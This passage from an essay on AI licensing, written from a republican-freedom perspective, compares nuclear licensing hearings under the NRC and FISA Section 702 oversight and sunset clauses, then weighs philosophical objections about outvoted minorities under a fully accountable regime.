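Under the FRONTIER Act only the developer could ask for a hearing, and someone who just uses a model would probably have no right to sue in the EU courts. People who want governments to license AI often cite nuclear power as an example to follow, and American nuclear law has since 1954 entitled people to a hearing on somebody else's licence if the outcome may affect them. In practice, the regulator and the courts have made this right much harder to use than the statute suggests.

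### From application to appeal

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and sites that store nuclear waste. When a company applies, the NRC publishes a notice with instructions for requesting a hearing. Its staff check the proposal against the safety regulations and write a study of the environmental effects, and anyone may comment on the draft. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a separate committee of experts, advises on reactor hazards.

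Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act (*Hearings and judicial review* in the U.S. Code) requires the NRC to grant a hearing to "any person whose interest may be affected" and to admit that person as a party. This right applies when the NRC grants, suspends, revokes or amends a licence, and also when it makes rules about what licence holders may do.

A licensing board usually conducts the hearing. Its members have legal and technical expertise and don't work on the staff's review, but the board is part of the NRC. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners who head the agency, and a party then has 60 days to challenge the NRC's final order in a federal appeals court.

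The Act requires a hearing for some licences even if nobody objects. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), the commissioners have traditionally used these hearings to check the staff's work near the end of a case. The hearings are a useful safeguard because a bad application may attract no objectors if the neighbours are poor, badly informed or hoping for jobs.

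On paper, nuclear licensing does better on contestation than any of the AI regimes. A farmer who lives near a proposed reactor can question the company's evidence before a board that can rule against the company, and can go to court if the board gets the law wrong.

### Getting an objection admitted

The farmer must first be admitted to the licensing proceeding. In 1974 a federal appeals court rejected petitioners' argument that anyone with an affected interest was entitled to take part and that the regulator could ask for nothing more (Environmental Law Reporter, *BPI v. Atomic Energy Commission*, 1974). Today an outsider must also submit a "contention", a specific objection backed by enough information to show a genuine dispute with the applicant about a material point of law or fact. A calculation showing that the applicant has underestimated the risk of flooding might qualify, but a general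 fear of radiation would not.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, challenged the NRC's rules on contentions and lost in 1990. Go Syfert's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Comm'n* (1990) reproduces the judges' observation that the Act "nowhere describes the content of a hearing". Congress had required the NRC to hold hearings but had let it decide what they would involve.

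A republican can defend some filter of this kind. Pettit wants people to contest decisions by appealing to considerations that all sides recognise as relevant, and a board can't do much with an objection that no evidence could settle. But the filter also favours people who can afford a hydrologist and a lawyer. A local association can currently have an officer represent it, but in March 2026 the NRC proposed that only lawyers could represent groups, because amateurs often misunderstood the procedure and wasted time. Individuals could still represent themselves.

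That proposal, the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), reports that people have requested a hearing on nearly every application to build a large new reactor. The NRC held an evidentiary hearing on four of the eight applications it has granted for combined licences, which cover both construction and operation. Hearings were less common on applications to keep an existing reactor running. Boards rejected most of the contentions submitted in all types of case.

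The NRC could admit people at its discretion even if they had no legal right to take part, but this hardly helped them. The NRC found only two cases since 2004 in which a board had admitted anyone this way. In one, the objector had a right to take part anyway, and in the other, the commissioners reversed the board. The NRC proposed to abolish this route too.

These figures count hearings but don't show how often a hearing changed anything. All eight applications succeeded, but this is weak evidence because the count leaves out any that the NRC refused or the company withdrew. An objector might also have won a stricter condition without stopping the project, or a company might have improved its design because it expected objections. Finding out whether contestation gives people real influence would require comparing what objectors asked for with what they got in each case.

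### The ranch and the waste store

In *NRC v. Texas*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court considered whether people who are not parties to a licensing proceeding can challenge the licence in court. Interim Storage Partners wanted to store at least 5,000 tonnes of spent nuclear fuel in west Texas, in the world's most productive oilfield. Fasken, which grazes cattle and drills for oil nearby, asked for a hearing. The NRC accepted that the project might affect Fasken's interests, but a licensing board found that Fasken had not raised an admissible contention, and the commissioners agreed. Texas sent critical comments on the environmental study but never asked to become a party.

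The NRC granted a 40-year licence in September 2021. Fasken challenged its exclusion before the appeals court in Washington, which ruled against it in January 2023. Fasken and Texas also sued in another appeals court, which threw out the licence, ruling that Congress had never let the NRC license private waste stores away from reactors.

In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission et al. v. Texas et al* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. The majority relied on the word "party" in the statute on judicial review, which lets a "party aggrieved" by an NRC order go to court, whereas the Administrative Procedure Act uses the broader word "person". Under section 189a, an outsider becomes a party only when the NRC admits it. Sending in comments does not make someone a party, just as filing a supporting brief in a lawsuit does not make someone a litigant.

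Texas and Fasken also argued that they could sue without being parties because the NRC had exceeded its powers. The Court compared this argument to a Hail Mary pass, and its words now discourage exporters from suing over chip licences.

The majority did not think it had treated anyone unfairly. Texas could have asked to take part, and a court had already reviewed Fasken's exclusion. In that case Fasken argued only that it met the NRC's rules, although it could have argued that the rules were unlawful. Neither had told the NRC during licensing that it lacked the power to issue the licence.

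Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with two colleagues, thought Texas and Fasken had taken part in the proceeding by commenting on the environmental study, because the NRC could not issue the licence without such a study. He also objected to letting the NRC's own admission rules determine who could sue it, which he compared to letting "the fox guard the henhouse". He noted that the NRC had in effect kept out every outsider in this case, leaving only its staff and the applicant. The Regulatory Review's *A Merits Non-Dodge* (2025) calls the majority's reasoning formalist.

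The majority probably has the better reading of the statute, and Fasken missed some chances, although a challenge to the rules would have had to overcome the 1990 decision. But Gorsuch's worry is the republican one, that people have little control over an agency if it decides who may challenge it. A court can check whether the NRC applied its admission rules correctly, which is a real limit on the agency, but someone who loses on that point can't get a court to consider whether the licence was lawful.

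In this case nobody else was going to challenge the licence, because the only remaining party was the applicant that had received it. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the NRC had the power to grant the licence, though the majority hinted that it did and the dissenters were sure that it didn't. When only applicants can sue, courts seldom hear challenges to licences that an agency wrongly grants, though they can still hear challenges to wrongful refusals.

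### The cost of a hearing

The nuclear industry has complained for decades that hearings take too long. An NRC paper quotes several examples, including "Come on in, the Quagmire is Fine", a 1981 article by one of the agency's own lawyers, James Tourtellotte. He conceded that delays had several causes but considered the structure of the hearings a significant one. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) makes the same complaint about the present system, arguing that parties have sometimes spent years litigating points that hardly affected safety or the environment.

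This matters to republicans as well as investors. Pettit does not think anyone is entitled to a personal veto over public decisions, and an objector with a weak case who can hold up a reactor until the company runs out of money has something close to one. The company is then at that person's mercy. A good procedure must therefore let people object but also reach a final decision.

In October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that sets firm schedules for contested hearings. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that most hearings should now take about a year, when they often used to take several. The main change is that a hearing will start soon after a board admits a contention, whereas boards generally used to wait for the staff to finish their review.

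Starting early saves months and may reveal a problem while the applicant can still fix it cheaply. But objectors will have to make their case before they can read the staff's conclusions. To address this, the NRC's March proposal left time for a second round of hearings on objections based on new information. *NIA Public Comments*, from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors, supported keeping public hearings but called for boards to be strict with late objections.

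The NRC has loosened two other checks. Its *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) gives it more freedom over how it runs the hearings that the Act requires when nobody objects. In November it also told its independent safety committee to concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Each change is reasonable on its own, since a panel of eminent engineers doesn't need to study every copy of a reactor it has already approved. Together they mean that fewer people outside the staff will look closely at an ordinary application.

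### Captured, or doing as it was told?

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, as the Federal Communications Commission came to serve the holders of its radio licences. Hearings for outsiders are one defence against capture, because they bring in someone who is neither the regulator nor the applicant. But if the agency controls admission to the hearings, this defence is weakest when the agency has been captured, because it would then have a strong reason to find the outsiders' contentions inadmissible.

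It is hard to tell from the outside whether the industry has captured the NRC. A hearing without outsiders could be a sign of capture, but an honest agency that had received only weak objections could hold one too. The recent push for speed is also ambiguous, because it suits the industry but elected politicians asked for it. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily and required it to decide certain reactor applications within 25 months. If voters' representatives want more reactors and the agency complies, a republican would call that control, at least as long as the people who live next to the reactors can still be heard.

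President Trump then went further than Congress. In Executive Order 14300 of May 23, 2025, he told the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and applications to keep existing ones running within a year. The NRC also had to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and rewrite its regulations in consultation with the White House budget office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency. The NRC reads the deadlines as requiring approval only if an application meets the requirements, so they don't oblige it to license an unsafe reactor. Still, an official running out of time may find it easier to approve an application than to explain a delay to the president.

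Another 2025 order required independent agencies, including the NRC, to send their important regulations to the White House for review. The president also removed an NRC commissioner that year, before the Supreme Court had settled whether he could dismiss such officials at will.

### Who can fire the regulator

The Court settled most of that question on June 29, 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it held 6–3 that the president had lawfully fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a cause, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that allowed Congress to bar presidents from firing the heads of independent agencies except for misconduct or neglect.

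The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that the ruling probably applies to other commission-run agencies that exercise executive power, for example by issuing binding regulations and deciding cases, as the NRC does. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reports that the Court preserved the Federal Reserve's independence in a second case decided the same day. So the central bank, the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of an unelected body whose discretion need not threaten freedom, has kept its removal protection, while most comparable agencies have lost theirs.

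There is a democratic case for the ruling. Voters elect the president but not nuclear commissioners. If commissioners whom nobody could dismiss decided that no reactor would ever be safe enough, or that every reactor was, the public could only wait for their terms to end or get Congress to pass a law, and either might take years. This should trouble anyone who thinks power is arbitrary when the people under it don't control it.

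But a president who can fire commissioners for any reason can fire them for refusing to help a friend or punish a critic. He usually won't need to, because commissioners who want to keep their jobs will guess what he would like, much as the clever slave studies his master's moods. When the Court let the dismissal stand in 2025 while it considered the case, Justice Elena Kagan gave a related warning that the president could now "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", as quoted in the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

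The dilemma is less severe if we separate an agency's general policy from its decisions in particular cases. Voters have a good claim to decide how much risk to accept from nuclear power and how long an application should take. They can judge a president who sets such a policy openly, and the May 2025 order was at least public and applied to every applicant. They have no similar claim to decide whether one company gets its licence, and they would seldom find out if a president decided it for them by telephone. Protection from dismissal used to help keep politics out of particular cases, but it also reduced the president's control over policy. The Court has now given the president more control over both policy and particular cases.

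Congress could still require White House instructions to a licensing agency to be written and public, and forbid instructions about individual applications. Courts could enforce those rules if someone had the right to sue. A company favoured by the president would not sue, so enforcement would depend on others having that right. This makes the narrow reading of "party" in *NRC v. Texas* more serious than it would be if the commissioners were secure in their jobs.

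After *Slaughter*, an American AI commission probably could not have the independence that the NRC was supposed to have, because its members would regulate and decide cases, so the president could dismiss them. This strengthens the argument for Anthropic's draft bill, under which the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, whom no president can fire. Congress may also have more room to protect hearing officers from dismissal than agency heads, since *Slaughter* concerned agency leaders.

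### Reactors have neighbours

A reactor stays in one place, so it is fairly easy to say whom it might affect. The NRC asks objectors to show a personal stake in the outcome, such as living nearby. An AI model that could help someone spread a disease puts everyone at some risk without singling anyone out, and the EU's clementine rule shuts people out in that situation. A law that copied section 189a might therefore admit a model's business customers, who have contracts, and exclude the public. Congress would have to say who could speak for the public, perhaps by giving that right to state governments or to organisations that meet published criteria. Somebody other than the licensing authority should decide who qualifies.

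Time is a bigger difference. The NRC took more than five years to decide on the Texas waste store, which was tolerable for a licence lasting 40 years. Even its new six-month hearings would last for much of an AI model's commercial life. There are also far more models than reactors, and an authority that received a new version every few weeks could not hold a hearing on each. It would do better to hold one hearing on the criteria and another only when a model raised some new danger.

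Objectors to an AI model would also have less evidence to work with. The NRC publishes most of its licensing documents online, and engineers outside the industry can check a calculation about cooling pipes. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models are newer and less settled, and publishing the full results might teach people how to misuse the model. An outsider who had to show a genuine dispute of fact before seeing those results would nearly always fail. The law could let experts with security clearance examine the evidence on the public's behalf, but the public would then have to trust experts whose work it could not see.

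In its March proposal, the NRC asked whether it should abolish contentions altogether, which might suit AI licensing better than the system the NRC uses. People with a stake in the outcome would submit comments without first having to prove they had a case worth hearing, and the NRC would have to give them a decision on each comment. This is less than a hearing, since nobody could question the applicant's witnesses. But an authority could do this in weeks, and people who received a decision might be able to challenge it in court if Congress wrote the law so that commenting made them parties.

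## Do expiry dates and secret courts control power? The record of US surveillance law

The public will often be unable to see the evidence that an AI model is dangerous. A licensing regime could make up for this by letting a court examine the evidence in secret and by making the government's powers expire unless the legislature renews them. American surveillance law has done both since 2008.

### A court that hears one side

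Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after a Senate committee found that the executive had long spied on Americans because of their political views. The act created a secret court of federal judges picked by the chief justice. To put someone under surveillance, the government had to show the court probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

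Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed that step for foreigners abroad. It let intelligence agencies make American phone, email and cloud companies hand over these people's communications, including those with Americans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court a certification describing how the agencies will choose targets, protect Americans' messages and search what they collect. If the court approves it, the agencies can pick their own targets for up to a year. Michigan Public (2026) reports that they collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners annually. An AI authority that held one hearing on its criteria and none on individual models would work similarly.

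The court usually hears only from the government, and in those cases only the government can appeal. A company that receives a directive can challenge it, as Yahoo did without success under a predecessor of Section 702. Nobody tells the targets about the surveillance, so they can't challenge it.

### What the approval figures leave out

Critics call the court a rubber stamp, and one set of official figures supports them. The Justice Department (2026) reported that in 2025 the government filed 250 final applications for electronic surveillance of particular targets. The court approved all of them, eight with modifications.

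The courts' administrators instead count proposed applications, which the government must normally submit a week ahead, and they include those for physical searches. Of 257 proposals in 2025, the court granted 157 without changes, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 outright. The two counts differ because the Justice Department counts only the final version, and the government often rewrites or withdraws a proposal when the court objects.

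So the perfect score does not show that the judges accept whatever officials want, and the count of modifications does not show that they are strict, since a modification might remove a target or merely correct a date. Officials also learn what the judges will accept and stop asking for anything else. An AI court that approved 98 per cent of shutdown requests would be just as hard to judge, because the court might be timid, or officials might fear it and bring only the requests they expected it to approve. Neither count includes approvals under Section 702, each of which can cover many thousands of targets.

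### Violations after approval

What agencies did after the court approved their surveillance is more revealing. In 2011 the court ruled that the National Security Agency (NSA) had violated the law and the Constitution by collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year under Section 702, and the agency changed its procedures. Between 2020 and early 2022, the FBI made more than 278,000 improper searches of surveillance databases, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. It looked up protesters, journalists, members of Congress, campaign donors and victims of crime. The court described "persistent and widespread violations" but approved the programme again.

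The court depends on the government to report such violations. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, said in 2013 that it lacked the capacity to investigate them itself. Government lawyers did report many, but Pettit requires that people's influence over power not depend on anyone's goodwill, and this court's influence depends on officials' willingness to report their own side.

Still, the FBI's searches using Americans' details fell. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* gives the FBI's estimate of up to 3.4 million searches in the year to November 2021. The Associated Press' *Report finds big drop in FBI’s use of intelligence database* (2025) puts the number at 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, and Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports a rise to 7,413 in 2025.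 The FBI changed its counting method during this period, which exaggerates the drop. Most of the drop came after the FBI redesigned its search system but before Congress tightened the law in 2024. The approaching expiry date probably helped, since the FBI wanted Congress to renew the law and needed to show a better record.

### Someone to argue the other side

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed how far American surveillance reached. Two years later Congress told the court to appoint an outside advocate with a security clearance when a case raised a new or significant legal question, unless the court found this inappropriate.

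The best evidence that advocates can influence the court comes from 2018. Congress had just required agencies to keep a record of searches for Americans, and the FBI proposed procedures that did not separate those searches from the rest. The advocates argued that the procedures broke the new law. The court agreed, and a higher surveillance court upheld the ruling in 2019.

Advocates have had less success arguing that the FBI needs a warrant to search the collected data for information about an American. The surveillance court rejected this argument, but a federal judge in New York accepted it, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*. A defendant made the argument in the New York case. Because the government had prosecuted him, he knew about the surveillance and had a lawyer to contest it. The judge still allowed the evidence, finding that the agents had acted in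 good faith.

An advocate who loses cannot appeal. Some members of Congress have wanted to change this, but the Congressional Research Service doubts that the Constitution would allow it, because the ruling does not injure the advocate. In 2024 Congress extended the use of advocates to the yearly review of Section 702, again with an exception if the court finds an appointment inappropriate or likely to cause delay.

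One-sided hearings are much harder to justify in AI licensing than in surveillance. A spy agency can't warn its target, but a developer has to know about an order to obey it, and already knows its own model better than the government does. Lawyers with security clearances could therefore see nearly all the evidence and answer it for the developer. Outside advocates would be more useful to the people whom secrecy does shut out, such as a model's users and those it might harm. Such advocates would also be needed for orders like the ones Britain is considering, which a supplier might never hear about.

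### Six deadlines

Congress has never made Section 702 permanent. Each renewal has come with a new expiry date.

| Deadline | What Congress did | Main changes to the law |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2012 | Renewed it for five years | None |
| December 31, 2017 | Extended it to January 19, 2018, then renewed it for six years | New rules for searching the data |
| December 31, 2023 | Extended it to April 19, 2024, in the annual defence bill | None |
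| April 19, 2024 | Renewed it for two years | Tighter rules for FBI searches, more companies covered |
| April 20, 2026 | Extended it to April 30, then to June 12 | None |
| June 12, 2026 | Let it lapse | |

Congress barely reviewed the law before first renewing it. The Senate debated the renewal for two days between Christmas and New Year, rejected every amendment and passed the House's bill. The court's 2011 ruling against the NSA was still classified, so members of Congress could study it in private but could not discuss it with voters, who could not read it until August 2013.

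The next renewal achieved more. It contained the rule on recording searches that the advocates enforced later that year. It also generally required the FBI to get a court order before reading an American's messages in a criminal investigation unrelated to national security, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024) explains. The American Action Forum's *Reviewing Proposed FISA Reforms* mistakenly says that the renewal added only reporting requirements.

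*The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (CyberScoop, 2026) counts 56 changes that Congress made to the law in 2024, and reports that supporters and critics cannot agree on what the resulting numbers show. A proposal to require warrants fell one vote short in the House. A deadline also gives the people who hold a power a chance to ask for more of it, and some of the changes expanded the agencies' powers. The new law let them demand help from more kinds of companies and collect information about the international drug trade.

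In April 2026, Congress mostly debated how long to extend the surveillance powers before debating them again. House Republican leaders lost votes on a five-year renewal and on the 18-month one that President Trump wanted, Michigan Public (2026) reported. After midnight the House agreed to a ten-day extension, which the Senate approved later that morning without a roll call, according to the Associated Press' *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies* (2026). The House then tied a three-year renewal to a ban on a central bank digital currency, which the Senate majority leader told ABC News (2026) would be "very, very hard" to pass. On April 30, hours before the powers were due to expire, Congress extended them for six weeks. The House vote was 261 to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026).

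By June the renewal was caught up in a fight over who should lead the intelligence agencies (DiMolfetta 2026, *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*). Trump had chosen a mortgage official, Bill Pulte, to run them temporarily, and Democratic support for the law collapsed. The House failed to pass another short extension and left for a recess. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, the day Anthropic received its letter from Howard Lutnick.

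### Nine months of grace

Missing the deadline changed almost nothing. The court had reportedly approved a new one-year certification in March, and existing orders outlast the statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. Companies must still obey the directives they received, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. The agencies can go on collecting until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. That nine-month delay makes the deadline hard to take seriously. The agencies had the same protection in 2024, when the court reportedly renewed its approval two weeks before the deadline.

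The lapse did shift the burden of passing a bill from the programme's critics to its supporters, which is what a republican theorist hopes a sunset clause will do. If the law had been permanent, the critics would have had to pass a bill and probably overcome a veto. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the new members take their seats in January. Jim Himes, a senior Democrat who supports the programme, wants Congress to renew it before then because next year "it's going to be a very different 702" (quoted in Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*).

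*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that Congress had not restored the law by early December. Supporters plan to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, which few members dare to vote against and which may also include the new limits on chip exports. Voters also had little information for judging the earlier votes. In April, the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the court's March order within 15 days, but the government had apparently not published it by late June, after the law had lapsed.

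### A lapse with consequences

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks in 2001, let the FBI obtain a court order for almost any business records relevant to a terrorism or spying investigation. The NSA used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls until Congress ended this in 2015. The section expired on March 15, 2020, because the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal, and Congress has not restored it.

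This lapse gradually reduced the government's power. The law returned to a narrower version from 1998, but the broader version still applies to investigations that began before the deadline and to offences that occurred before it. According to the Justice Department, the government made only three applications for business records in 2025.

The FBI could manage without the lapsed power partly because it has other ways to get records. It can send a national security letter, which demands certain phone, bank or credit records without a judge's approval. In 2025 it made more than 29,000 requests this way. These letters existed before the lapse, so the number doesn't prove that the FBI switched to them. But a sunset clause on one power does little if officials have another that serves the same purpose.

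### Emergencies without end

Emergency powers also have expiry dates. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 because some emergencies had never ended, including one from the banking crisis of 1933. An emergency now lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it. *Never-Ending Emergencies* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2023) cites a Brennan Center count showing that presidents had declared 76 emergencies under the act by May 2023 and that 41 were still in force, the oldest from 1979. Congress had ended one of them, the Covid-19 emergency, with President Biden's agreement.

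The one-year limit on emergencies is meant to restrain the president, but the president can extend an emergency each year by signing a notice. Congress could at first end an emergency by its own vote, until the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such votes were invalid unless the president could veto them. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes therefore takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

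A president can even undo another law's sunset clause by declaring an emergency, as happened with export controls between 2001 and 2018. To keep most of the rules in force after the Export Administration Act expired, President Bush declared that foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology would be a national emergency. He and the next two presidents renewed the declaration every year. In June 2026, two Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap that Section 702's expiry would leave.

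### Do sunset clauses work elsewhere?

Emily Berman's "The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions" (2013) questions whether expiry dates lead to the serious review they are meant to prompt. British experience supports this doubt. Parliament renewed the power to imprison foreign terrorism suspects in 2003 and 2004, and gave it up only after a court ruled against it. Canada let two counter-terrorism powers lapse in 2007, but the police had hardly used them, and its Parliament restored both in 2013.

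Colorado began putting sunset clauses on ordinary state agencies in 1976. Most other American states followed, but several gave up because the reviews took a lot of work and seldom closed an agency. Texas kept its system and has abolished dozens of agencies. A commission with its own staff studies each agency and holds public hearings before the legislature votes. Texas legislators therefore have a source of information besides the agency itself, which the public lacked when Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012.

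### The Roman dictator

The time limit that republicans most admired comes from ancient Rome. In an emergency, a consul named a dictator to carry out a particular task, usually on the Senate's advice. The dictator had to step down when he finished the task, or after six months at the latest. In Livy's account, Cincinnatus rescued a trapped Roman army and returned to his farm in about two weeks.

Machiavelli argued in his *Discourses* that the dictatorship did Rome no harm as long as it kept this form, and he credited the six-month limit only in part. The dictator also could not appoint himself or change the constitution, and the consuls, Senate and tribunes stayed in place while he served. Machiavelli contrasted this with the ten men whom Rome appointed to write its laws around 450 BC. No other magistrates watched them, and they refused to leave when their term ended. The limit on dictators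 also failed once Sulla, and then Caesar, had armies that nobody in Rome could resist.

From a republican point of view, even the early Roman dictator had an advantage over a modern president with emergency powers, because someone else decided whether there was an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary alone would decide whether there was one.

### Writing a better expiry date

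An expiry date is a weak check if the holder of the power can renew it, as presidents can with national emergencies. A law on AI licensing should require Congress to vote on any renewal of the licensing authority's emergency power, preferably in a separate bill. Congress cannot stop a later Congress from attaching the renewal to the defence bill, but it can set the expiry date for a month with little other business early in a new term, when members have had time to study the subject and voters have recently elected them.

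Members also need some evidence from outside the authority. The statute could require an independent inspector to report on every order, including those that officials threatened but never issued, six months before the deadline. The government should publish any secret court rulings by then, with dangerous technical details removed. If it does not, the power should lapse, which would give officials a reason to finish a declassification review on time.

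Deciding what should happen if Congress does nothing is harder. Existing orders should not stay in force for most of a year, the way surveillance certifications do. A month would give the government enough time to justify them some other way. The law should also bar officials from replacing the lapsed power with an emergency declaration or an is-informed letter, or the deadline would make as little difference as it did to exporters after 2001.

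But letting the power lapse completely would be reckless. Section 702 lapsed amid a quarrel over a mortgage official, and a power to stop dangerous models could lapse for an equally poor reason. FISA's fallback is better. After the last certification expires in March 2027, the agencies will still be able to spy on foreigners through American companies, but they will generally have to show a judge probable cause for each target. An AI statute could work the same way. If Congress failed to renew the emergency power, the government could still stop a model, but it would have to persuade a judge first. Officials would then have a strong reason to seek renewal, and members of Congress could refuse it without leaving the country defenceless.

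## Would a fully accountable regime still dominate those who are outvoted?

Suppose a country passed a licensing law that met all seven conditions, with an independent tribunal to hear appeals. A developer, or the people who wanted to use its models, could still lose every vote on what the rules should be and every appeal against how officials applied them.

Someone who always loses the vote does not seem to control much. Republicans cannot easily dismiss this, though many people would call it democracy and see no problem. Some philosophers think it ruins republican theory. Their arguments are about states in general rather than AI, but they also apply to a licensing authority.

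### One vote among millions

The simplest objection is about the size of each person's share in control:

1. A state avoids dominating people only if they control how it interferes with them.
2. Each person's share in that control is one vote among millions and a right to complain.
3. So small a share almost never changes the result, so the person who has it does not control the state.
4. Giving everyone else an equally small share does not change this.

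Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, illustrates the last step with a gang that attacks one of its own members. The victim may have had as much say in the gang's decisions as anyone else, but he plainly does not control what the others do to him.

Pettit's usual answer is that anyone who demanded more than an equal share would be demanding power over other people. This explains why the victim cannot have extra votes, but not why he should put up with the attack. Pettit (2026) gives a better answer in *Domination and Subordination*. He agrees that no citizen can turn the state's commands into commands to himself, but argues that citizens can jointly constrain the state in a way that protects each of them. They can uphold a right to leave, which stops the state from trapping people, and the rule of law and independent courts, which stop it from singling people out.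 They can also use elections and public challenges to limit which laws it imposes on everyone.

The gang can single out any member it likes. An authority that had to apply one published rule to everybody, and defend each refusal before a tribunal, could not treat a developer that way. So Pettit can distinguish the outvoted developer from the gang's victim. But "control" no longer means what it did when Andrea gave Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard. A system that everyone controls together protects the developer, much as rules that bind the directors benefit a small shareholder, but the developer does not control the authority in the ordinary sense.

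Rousseau tried to avoid this problem by arguing that, under the right conditions, people who lose a vote are only mistaken about what they themselves wanted as citizens. Pettit rejects this. He sees no reason why a minority should regard the majority's will as its own, and he thinks a state that simply did what the majority commanded would dominate the dissenters.

Equal votes are not enough either, because voters can count as equally influential and still never decide anything. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit quotes, counts two voters as equally influential if they would be equally likely to decide the outcome, assuming that all patterns of other votes are equally likely. On a committee of five, any member's four colleagues can vote yes or no in 16 ways. Six of these are ties, so each member has a 6 in 16 chance of casting the deciding vote. If three members always vote together,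 the other two still count as equally influential by this definition, but they will never cast the deciding vote. Kolodny accepts that his definition allows persistent minorities of this kind. Pettit cannot accept this, so he needs the contestatory side of democracy as well as the electoral one.

### Three masters and a slave

Simpson also has a more ambitious objection. He imagines three masters, any two of whom could overpower a slave, though none could do it alone. If one master is hostile and the others are kind, the slave depends on the kindness of the other two. If all three are kind, he still depends on it, because any two might change their minds. Either way, he would be wise to stay on good terms with them. Simpson then argues as follows:

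1. According to Pettit, a powerful person's kindness or moral principles do not make anyone else free. Only an outside check on that person can.
2. The final check on the state is the people's readiness to resist it, by revolution if necessary.
3. The people are not an organised body. They have this power only because they could act together.
4. But then any other group also has the power it would have if its members acted together, including the power to attack any individual.
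5. The only protection against such groups is other people, who could form a dangerous group themselves. So everyone always lives under somebody's power.

A republican could deny that unorganised groups have such powers, but would then also have to deny that the people have power over the state. Simpson concludes that nobody can have republican freedom, not even kings and generals. People must rely on one another's civic virtue, which on Pettit's account cannot be what makes them free.

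For licensing, this means the seven conditions would protect a developer only until enough voters, officials and companies agreed to abolish or ignore them. A better statute would not help, because the same coalition could get rid of it too.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that people who might join forces do not yet have the power they would have if they did. Their example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her. Suppose two of them want to. Each would have to know that the other was willing, and they would need an obvious plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society, neither can safely find out whether the other is willing, because the other might be appalled. The two therefore have no power over her yet, though they could become a danger to her.

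Citizens who want to resist a government are better placed, at least in a working democracy. Everyone knows that many people would support a protest against a cancelled election, and civic groups are ready to organise one. Lovett and Pettit add that the same habits make it hard to raise a crowd against a random individual, since most people would take the victim's side.

Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, make a similar reply using a model from game theory. In the model, it is rational for a person to intervene against someone else's action if stopping it matters more to him than the burden of intervening. He is able to stop the action if he would intervene when he cared enough, and if intervening would work. A single person who cares enough will nearly always act, but the members of a group may not, since each may doubt that the others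 will join in. Ingham and Lovett therefore say that a group has an ability only if its members would coordinate when each cared enough. They think most groups would fail to do so, but that the citizens of a well-ordered republic could coordinate against at least some officials.

They also allow republicans to ignore some dangers. A man might want so badly to hold his housemate captive that a long prison sentence would not deter him. Such a man is logically possible, but the law constrains people enough if it deters everyone except someone like him.

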